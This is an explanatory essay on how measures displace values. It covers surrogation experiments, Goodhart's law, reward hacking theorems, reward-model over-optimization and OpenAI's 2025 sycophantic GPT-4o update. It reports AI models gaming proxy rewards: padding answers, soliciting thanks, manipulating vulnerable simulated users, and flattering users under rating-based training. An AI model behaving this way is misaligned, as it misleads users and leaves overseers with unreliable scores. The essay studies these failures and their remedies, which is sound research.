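Experiments make it easier to separate incentives from values. Accounting researchers have run several on "surrogation", in which managers treat a measure of a strategy as though it were the strategy. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term in *Lost in Translation*. For example, a company might decide to delight its customers and track this with a survey. This becomes surrogation when managers act as if the strategy were to raise survey scores.

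The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick argued that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Choi and colleagues based their predictions on this work. In two experiments, people were more prone to surrogation, treating a measure as if it were the strategy itself, when their pay depended on one measure of the strategy than when it depended on several. With several measures, people presumably remember that none of them is the whole strategy.

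In a later study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), the same researchers found that people surrogated less when they had helped select the strategy. Taking part in discussions without having a say in the choice did not necessarily reduce surrogation, according to a summary in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019).

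Akinyele's own experiment used 80 online workers as stand-ins for managers. They read a short business case and made decisions about it. Some had fixed pay and others had performance pay, and the company's culture emphasized either control or flexibility. Everyone received $2.50 and could earn up to $9.00 in total. Workers with performance pay surrogated significantly more than those with fixed pay. Culture made no detectable difference, but that comparison had only about 40 people on each side, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

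The effects of pay are somewhat hard to interpret, since someone whose bonus depends on a survey score has a reason to raise it even if she knows that it isn't customer satisfaction. A later study, *Surrogation*, is more informative because it found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay didn't depend on it. Its results also support the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than distinguishing the measure from the strategy.

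Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2022), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, recorded brain activity while people processed phrases about measures and phrases about strategies. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to the measures than to the strategies. Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This association doesn't establish that making people slow down would reduce surrogation, but it fits the idea that people fall back on the measure when they aren't thinking hard.

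Bill Tayler, one of the researchers behind the first experiments, and Michael Harris turned these findings into advice in a *Harvard Business Review* article that the NZ Herald reprinted. They recommend letting the people who carry out a strategy help formulate it, loosening the link between metrics and pay, and using several metrics. Their main example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Harris and Tayler argue that the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships, and that selling each customer more products was only its metric for this.

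Wells Fargo is a weak example of surrogation, though. An employee who secretly opens an account to meet a quota probably doesn't believe he is building a relationship. The bank later stopped paying employees for such sales, dropped its sales goals, and began using at least a dozen metrics. Those changes would reduce fraud whether employees had confused the metric with the strategy or only feared missing their targets.

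The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow claim that people can treat a measure as the thing measured even without being paid to. They don't show how often this becomes a lasting change in what someone values. The best evidence for that still comes from cases like the law schools, where incentives are much harder to rule out as the explanation.

### The case for metrics

Nguyen grants that metrics do a lot of good. A step count can get an inactive person walking, and if she bought the Fitbit to overcome her own weak will, it arguably gives her more control over her life. Metrics also make goals clear. Nguyen compares this to a game, in which players know exactly what to do and how well they have done it. When a whole profession shares a metric, its members can quickly justify their decisions to each other.

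Large groups need this clarity to act together, because people with little shared background must be able to apply the same target in the same way. Nguyen thinks the benefits can outweigh the drawbacks for aims such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates.

Metrics also help outsiders check on officials. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter about the hide, an old English unit of land defined as the amount needed to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so people could use it to judge what land was worth to them. But only locals could judge what counted as a hide. An acre is less informative, but a distant official can measure it, and so can a farmer who suspects that the local assessor is favouring his friends.

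MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* defends metrics more bluntly, comparing their critics to people who blame speedometers for drunk driving. It holds that serious leaders take responsibility for the metrics they impose on others. It also quotes the historian Jerry Muller, a well-known critic, who says the problem is "not metrics, but metric fixation." Nguyen could accept that, since he doesn't object to proxies under reflective control. The speedometer comparison is less convincing, because a speedometer measures what a speed limit restricts, whereas a user can be satisfied with an answer that did him no good.

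In response to the case for metrics, Nguyen argues that we tend to see their benefits clearly and overlook a drawback. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argued that people find out which goals suit them by living with them for a while and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them delicately, and he came home happy. He could make this change because he was free to adjust his goal, whereas people who wear a Fitbit can't adjust how it counts steps.

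Nguyen thinks choosing better metrics won't solve the problem, because an institution needs measures rigid enough for many different people to apply identically, and that rigidity makes them poor personal values. He proposes "value federalism", in which people accept standardized goals for large joint projects and keep other goals for their communities and themselves.

Nguyen's argument is mostly about what is good for the person or small group that adopts a metric. A company that evaluates an assistant with millions of users is a large institution and can't judge every conversation by feel. The argument isn't a reason for it to abandon metrics, but it does suggest that a scoring rule everyone can apply in the same way will tend to suit the average user. An expert who wants two lines or a beginner who needs a patient explanation may be worse off. Publishing the score makes the company easier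 to check, but only on what the score measures.

### What carries over to AI systems

Application capture can affect people who build AI systems as easily as academics, though Nguyen's paper isn't about AI. It can happen even if nobody rewrites the description of a top score. After complaints about curt replies, one engineer might add some points for warmth to a judge's rubric, and a few months later another might double them. A warm reply that encourages a hopeless plan could then outscore a dry one that points out the flaw, even though both engineers would sincerely endorse the company's published principles.

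The surrogation experiments are relevant to those engineers too, although no participant was training a model. They suggest that a busy reviewer looking at a single score is at particular risk of surrogation, and that it may help to let the people who run evaluations choose what "helpful" should mean, rather than only inviting them to discuss it. The experiments give no reason to expect the same effect in a language model. Their explanation depends on how people save mental effort, and a model that confuses a measure with a value might do so for different reasons.

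Knowing that a measure is flawed is less of a safeguard in training than in management. An employee who sees that a metric is flawed can sometimes ignore it and do the right thing. Training responds only to the score, so a team that never mistakes the proxy for the value can still produce a model that fits the proxy better. The team's knowledge helps only if someone changes the scoring rule or stops the run.

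It is much less clear whether an AI system can itself undergo application capture. Nguyen's academic sincerely believes that he values understanding. An assistant may write that it wants to help, but it learned to write such sentences in training, possibly the same training that rewarded it for flattering people. To call the statement sincere, we would need evidence that something inside the model corresponds to it and guides what the model does, and we would also need evidence to call it insincere. Without such evidence, we can still identify where the statement, the scoring rule and the model's behaviour differ.

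Claims that a model reflects on its standards also need care, because a model can easily produce a thoughtful-sounding review of a rubric. It has reflective control over a proxy, in Nguyen's sense, only if its review can lead it to change or drop the proxy. Researchers could test for this by giving a model judge cases in which the rubric favours an answer that left users worse off, asking it to review the rubric, and then having it score new cases of the same kind. If it criticizes the rubric well but keeps scoring the same way, its review did not control the proxy. If its scores move toward the answers that helped users, it has at least the practical part of reflective control, whether or not it cares about helping anyone.

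## Why does pursuing a measure pull it away from the value?

Training can widen the gap between a proxy and its target value even if nobody edits the rubric or forgets what it was for. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the popular version is much broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

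The popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally, because developers have trained useful assistants on imperfect reward models. It also doesn't explain what goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization, the search for whatever scores highest, causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper describes four ways this can happen.

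### Four mechanisms

In regressional Goodhart, choosing high scores also means choosing errors that raised them. If a judge's scores vary somewhat at random, the highest-scoring of a hundred answers is probably good, but the judge has probably also overrated it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for high scores reaches unusual answers, for which the relationship between the measure and the value no longer holds. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be more helpful because they leave out less. A reward model trained on such answers may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they have seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

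Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure without affecting whatever made it track the value. Users often thank an assistant that has helped them, so thanks are decent evidence of help. But if a developer rewards thanks, the assistant may learn to ask for them, which produces more thanks without more help. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades.

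In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals responds to the measure. Suppose a developer pays contractors to write example answers, with a bonus for each answer that a judge scores highly. The contractors may find out which phrases the judge favours and put them in every answer. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras.

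Gao and colleagues note that overlong answers could also be a causal problem, if informative answers tend to be long and the model has learned to add length without information. The fix depends on which problem it is. If the reward model has never seen very long answers, adding human judgments of such answers to its training data should help. If the model is padding its answers, the developer needs comparisons between answers that contain the same information at different lengths.

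### Selecting partly for luck

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let an answer's measured score be $M = V + N$, where $V$ is its value and $N$ is independent noise. Both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of an answer with score $m$ is then

$$E[V \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(N)} = \frac{m}{2}$$

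On average, half of a high score is value and half is luck. The table shows what happens when someone generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Answers to choose from | Score of the winner | Its expected value | Expected value if one could select on value itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Value rises all the way down the table, so selecting by the measure is much better than choosing at random. But the gap between score and value grows with the number of answers, so the more answers a team searches, the less accurately the score predicts helpfulness.

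Manheim and Garrabrant think this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. These views are compatible because a discount can correct the forecast without improving the choice. Halving every score in the example makes the forecast accurate, but the same answer still has the highest score, so the expected value of the top-scoring answer out of 100 is still 1.77. A discount changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others, for instance because the judge is less reliable on long answers. Otherwise the team needs a better measure. Averaging four independent scores for each answer would raise the expected value to 2.24.

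### Leaving part of the value out

Noise of this kind never makes value fall, but leaving part of the value out of the measure can. Suppose an answer of fixed length contains steps to follow and warnings about what could go wrong. Let $y$ be the share for steps and $x$ the share for warnings, so that $x + y = 1$, and let the value be $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. The square roots mean that the first few lines of each kind do more good than later ones. The proxy is $\sqrt{y}$, which measures only the steps.

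| Share for steps, $y$ | Measured score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the share of steps in an answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5, score and value rise together, so a team that tested the proxy only on answers in this range would find that it ranked them perfectly. Beyond 0.5, each added step does less good than the warning it replaces, so the value falls. By 0.9 it is back to its starting level, and an answer made up entirely of steps is worse still. The score rises throughout, so the team can't detect the turning point from the score alone.

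Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about such omissions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If optimizing the proxy settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum, so in the example, the warnings go to zero. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

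This alone doesn't make the proxy harmful, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. The omission does harm only if what the team left out matters enough. If warnings mattered only a tenth as much, so that the value was $0.1\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, moving from $y = 0.1$ to $y = 1$ would raise the value from 0.41 to 1.00, almost the maximum.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. An answer can't contain fewer than zero warnings, so the loss in the example is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but can measure only two of these. Whichever two the designer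 chooses, optimizing them eventually leaves things worse than at the start.

### Hackable rewards

A developer might hope to find a simplified proxy that avoids this problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions a system could take, such as the answers it could give. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

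$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy and the true objective are a hackable pair if some change of policy improves the proxy while making the true result worse, and an unhackable pair if no such change exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable with respect to the owner's goal, because a robot that cleans more of those two rooms never does worse overall. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which is worse for the owner because fewer rooms get cleaned.

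The unhackable example works because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A language model can give different answers with different probabilities, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose a tenant's question has an excellent, a decent and a useless answer, with true values of 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0. The proxy ranks all three correctly. But an assistant that always gives the decent answer has a true value of 6 and a proxy score of 4, while one that gives the excellent and useless answers equally often averages 5 on both. Switching from the first assistant to the second therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

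Skalse and colleagues proved that, if policies can randomize freely, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in trivial cases, where both rewards rank all policies identically or one is constant and therefore useless for training. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a shorter account of the work, adds that this also holds among only the policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy. With a finite list of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist, though according to the same account this probably doesn't help much in practice.

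The result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training will go wrong. A pair counts as hackable if a single change would raise the measure and lower the value, even if training would never find that change and the harm would be tiny. Showing that a reward is hackable is therefore weak evidence against using it. Only experiments can show whether training reaches the harmful changes.

### Over-optimized reward models

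The best-known measurements come from Gao and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models. They did this either by generating $n$ answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-$n$, or by training the language model with reinforcement learning.

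To measure how far optimization had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

It is zero if both policies give every answer the same probability, and large if the optimized policy often gives answers that the starting policy would almost never give. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

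$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ reflects how quickly they fade. In both cases, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the smaller reward model's own score keeps climbing. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and by twice that distance the gains have disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

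Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely did better than chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because value would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues suspected extremal Goodhart. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) propose that the reward models' errors weren't independent of value, because the features that earn an answer an undeserved score may also make it worse. They say more research is needed to find out why.

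*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) later found the same pattern with a different standard of truth. In one experiment, selecting candidates with a learned verifier worked best at around 512 candidates. At 2,048, the true reward had fallen to 0.10, although the verifier's scores were still rising. Selecting by executing the candidates kept improving the results, up to 0.83. The paper concludes that reality is the only reward function that nobody can game. That conclusion is too strong for helpfulness, because running a program can show that it works but not that it is what the user needed.

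These curves may also make the problem look easier to spot than it is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that large models rarely fail completely when this happens. Instead, they learn to look good under evaluation without achieving what the developers wanted, which a developer watching only for a sudden collapse could miss.

### Stopping early and staying close

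If value rises and then falls during training, one remedy is to stop near the peak. The proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, so someone has to keep measuring the value by other means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with human judgments kept out of training, adversarial prompts, and safety tests. Running these tests at several points during training would help find the peak.

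A common alternative is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximizes the reward $U$ minus a multiple of the KL divergence:

$$E_\pi[U] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

This $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the one in Gao and colleagues' curves.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the penalty can help. A model has three possible answers to a prompt:

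| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Answer C is the worst, but it has a spurious feature that the proxy rewards. C is rare at first, so the proxy correlates strongly with true quality, at about 0.88. Without a penalty for changing the starting model, training would make the model always give C, and average quality would fall from 0.74 to 0.40. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy gives A about 89% of the time, and average quality rises to 0.86. Making C common would require a large change from the starting model, and the penalty would outweigh C's slightly higher reward. If $\beta$ is only 0.005, the model gives C most of the time and quality falls to 0.55.

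The penalty thus helps only if the starting model rarely gives bad answers such as C. Choosing $\beta$, like choosing when to stop, also requires some evidence about true quality. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, training with the penalty produced no better gold score than training without it. In their experiments, the penalty had the same effect as early stopping, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

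Developers can also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that value is sure to rise at first if the system doesn't waste resources and the proxy covers the attributes people care about most in the current situation. Someone has to update the proxy as that situation changes. In the steps-and-warnings example, it makes sense to reward steps only up to $y = 0.5$. Collecting fresh human comparisons during training works on a similar principle. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same amount of optimization over several rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score but wouldn't remove the part of the gap caused by ordinary noise.

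### Rare answers with enormous scores

The KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as that size increases. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, unlike the heights of adults.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an enormous expected reward while hardly differing from the starting model and being no more useful, a result they call catastrophic Goodhart. Imagine an assistant that behaves normally except that, once in a million conversations, it writes a string that the reward model overrates by ten million points. Its average reward rises by ten, but nearly every user gets the same answer as before. In the proof, the policy assigns a total probability of $c/t$ to answers that score above some threshold $t$.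 This raises the average reward by about $c$, however high the threshold, while the KL divergence from the starting model shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of value, and value itself has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes value rise without limit too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly reports that Goodhart's law is very weak when errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, score and value are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

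Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for text with very high scores also found nothing extreme enough to cause the catastrophic case. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and newer reward models may behave differently. The theorem also shows only that catastrophic policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find one.

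A score with a maximum, such as a rating out of ten, rules out the catastrophic case but not the milder ones. In the example with three answers, no reward is above 0.64, but training without a penalty still selects the worst answer.

Light tails aren't enough either if the size of the errors depends on value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large random errors on middling ones. Although it doesn't systematically overrate or underrate answers of any quality, nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling answers that happened to be overrated, so a stricter cutoff can't make the selected answers better than middling.

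### Two different faults

People use "Goodhart's law" both for proxies that were sound until someone pursued them and for proxies that expressed another value from the start. Only a sound proxy can suffer a Goodhart effect in the strict sense, because the pursuit has to weaken an existing relationship between the proxy and the value. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the starting one. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of proxy, because it doesn't require the proxy to have been sound at the start.

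The proxy for steps and warnings shows a Goodhart effect. It was incomplete from the start, but raising it also raised value at first, and the connection broke only when it was pursued further. By contrast, the user preferences in Balepur and colleagues' study were a poor guide to help before anyone had trained a model on them. A team that adopts such preferences as its standard of help has replaced the target value during operationalization, and training only makes the consequences more visible.

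The remedies differ too. Early stopping can preserve the gains from a sound proxy, but there may be no gains to preserve if the proxy rewards flattery from the first update. Improving the reward model with more data and parameters can make the problem worse, because it brings the model closer to its labels. If the labels favor pleasing answers, the assistant will learn to please more reliably. Gao and colleagues' experiments couldn't reveal this fault, because their gold score was correct by definition. They describe the mismatch between labels and human intent as a separate source of over-optimization that their setup leaves out.

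The most direct way to tell the faults apart is to compare proxy and value on the starting model's answers, before any training. To continue the comparison during training, *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. A high correlation that later falls suggests a Goodhart effect, while one that is low from the start suggests that the proxy never expressed the value. The paper also proposes a "regret gap", the amount by which the proxy's gains exceed the true gains. Its calibration assumes that proxy and true reward move together during the first tenth of training, so it isn't a reliable check when the proxy might have been wrong from the start.

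The correlation between score and value can fall even while the average value rises. In the example with normal noise, the correlation is 0.71 across all answers but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. Those top answers are still far better than average. The correlation is lower because their scores are all similar, so luck accounts for more of the differences between them. A team that sees the correlation fall should also check whether the average value is rising or falling.

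### When a proxy is safe to pursue

Skalse and colleagues' theorem means that a proxy is safe against every possible change of policy only if it ranks policies exactly as the target value does. Such a proxy would hardly simplify that value. In practice, safety depends on how strongly the developer optimizes the proxy and what that optimization can damage.

Choosing among five finished assistants by their scores is fairly safe, because the team can check how well each one helped people before releasing one. Training on the same score is riskier, because it can produce behaviour nobody has examined. Training is reasonable if the score predicts real outcomes for the starting model's answers, a search for overrated answers finds few, and someone who can stop the run keeps checking outcomes with a measure not used in training. The amount of training should depend on how reliable those checks are.

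The developer must also consider what the score leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system can't change the omitted attributes, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy for the rest is a gain in value. Real systems rarely meet that condition fully, but some come close. A score for giving a train's correct departure time covers almost everything the user wants, and the assistant can't raise it by sacrificing much else. But a score for how reassured a patient feels is unsafe even with light training, because an assistant can raise it by leaving out bad news.

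## What happened when user ratings stood in for helpfulness?

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train an update of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them even when an independent opinion would have been better for them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release started.

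### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's statement of its principles, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, states that ChatGPT's goal is to help users explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec's principles. This makes application capture possible, because the ratings can change what counts as following a principle.

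A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. Several reward signals score each answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

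OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither post reports a training run with every change except the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

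An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9, and training uses a weighted average of the two signals. If one change gives the thumbs signal a fifth of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If a second change of the same size raises that share to two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. A team that tested each change separately would see the candid answer win both times.

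Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests also seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

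OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against its users' approval and launched the model because of the approval. But the A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so good ratings might have meant only that the training had worked.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

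OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment checks, planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

When OpenAI decided whether to launch, it judged success by user approval, so approval replaced the helpfulness it was meant to measure. Nobody at the company seems to have decided that helping people means pleasing them. OpenAI described its offline evaluations as a proxy for usefulness, and its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. The company reversed its decision within days, probably in part because it still had a written standard that the model's behaviour plainly violated.

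### What a rating leaves out

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should cut off his brother over an unpaid loan. The chatbot tells him he has every right to, drafts a message, and adds that he could still recover the money in court. He gives the answer a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up doesn't show whether he enjoyed reading the answer, already agreed with it, liked its sympathetic tone, or was glad he didn't have to write the message himself.

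The rating also doesn't measure whether the legal claim is true, which he probably can't check, or whether he will regret sending the message, and nobody asks the brother what he thinks. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that developers who collect feedback during an interaction end up training for signals that correlate with immediate approval.

Researchers had seen this problem well before the GPT-4o update. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user, even when they are no more truthful. Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate the users who were vulnerable to it.

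### Do people rate flattery higher?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, without knowing about that judgment. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had set it either to disapprove of users' actions or to endorse them about as often as leading commercial models do.

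Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. After the live conversations, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Changing the tone from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like didn't detectably change the effect on people's judgement, so agreement seems to have mattered more than tone.

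These experiments had no neutral condition, so people may have been marking down criticism rather than rewarding flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and found that people do reward flattery, at least for personal advice. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support and for recognizing their strengths, but not detectably higher for practical advice and new perspectives. In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not because its advice was more useful.

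Naveed and Fain compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, and the others had system prompts that made them objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They tested each version on ordinary questions and on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer.

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Final accuracy under pressure |
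|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

Another 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in satisfaction between the baseline and either sycophantic version. A developer choosing by satisfaction would therefore have rejected the objective version and had no clear reason to prefer the baseline to the sycophantic version that gave up nearly all its correct answers.

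Participants rated the chatbots in policy discussions, not on the questions where accuracy differed, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version may also have seemed colder, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of its manner from that of its disagreement.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as forecasting the stock market or dividing money with another person. People said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and 0.03 points less enjoyable.

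These results are compatible if approval rises as a chatbot becomes more agreeable, but only up to about the level of current commercial models. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was already sycophantic, as were all 54 other models they checked. Training on ratings could then make a candid model flatter people without pushing it past that level. The GPT-4o update doesn't fully fit this explanation, because the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic than its predecessor and users in the A/B tests still seemed to like it.

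### What agreeable answers do to people's judgement

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that talking to the ordinary chatbot generally improved decisions. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Across all tasks, it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most researchers would not have predicted this. Of the 249 experts in the study's survey, 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push choices further apart.

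This result need not contradict Cheng and colleagues' results, because the two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one. Flattering advice can be better than no advice and still be worse than candid advice. The comparison with candid advice matters more for a developer deciding which of two answers to reward.

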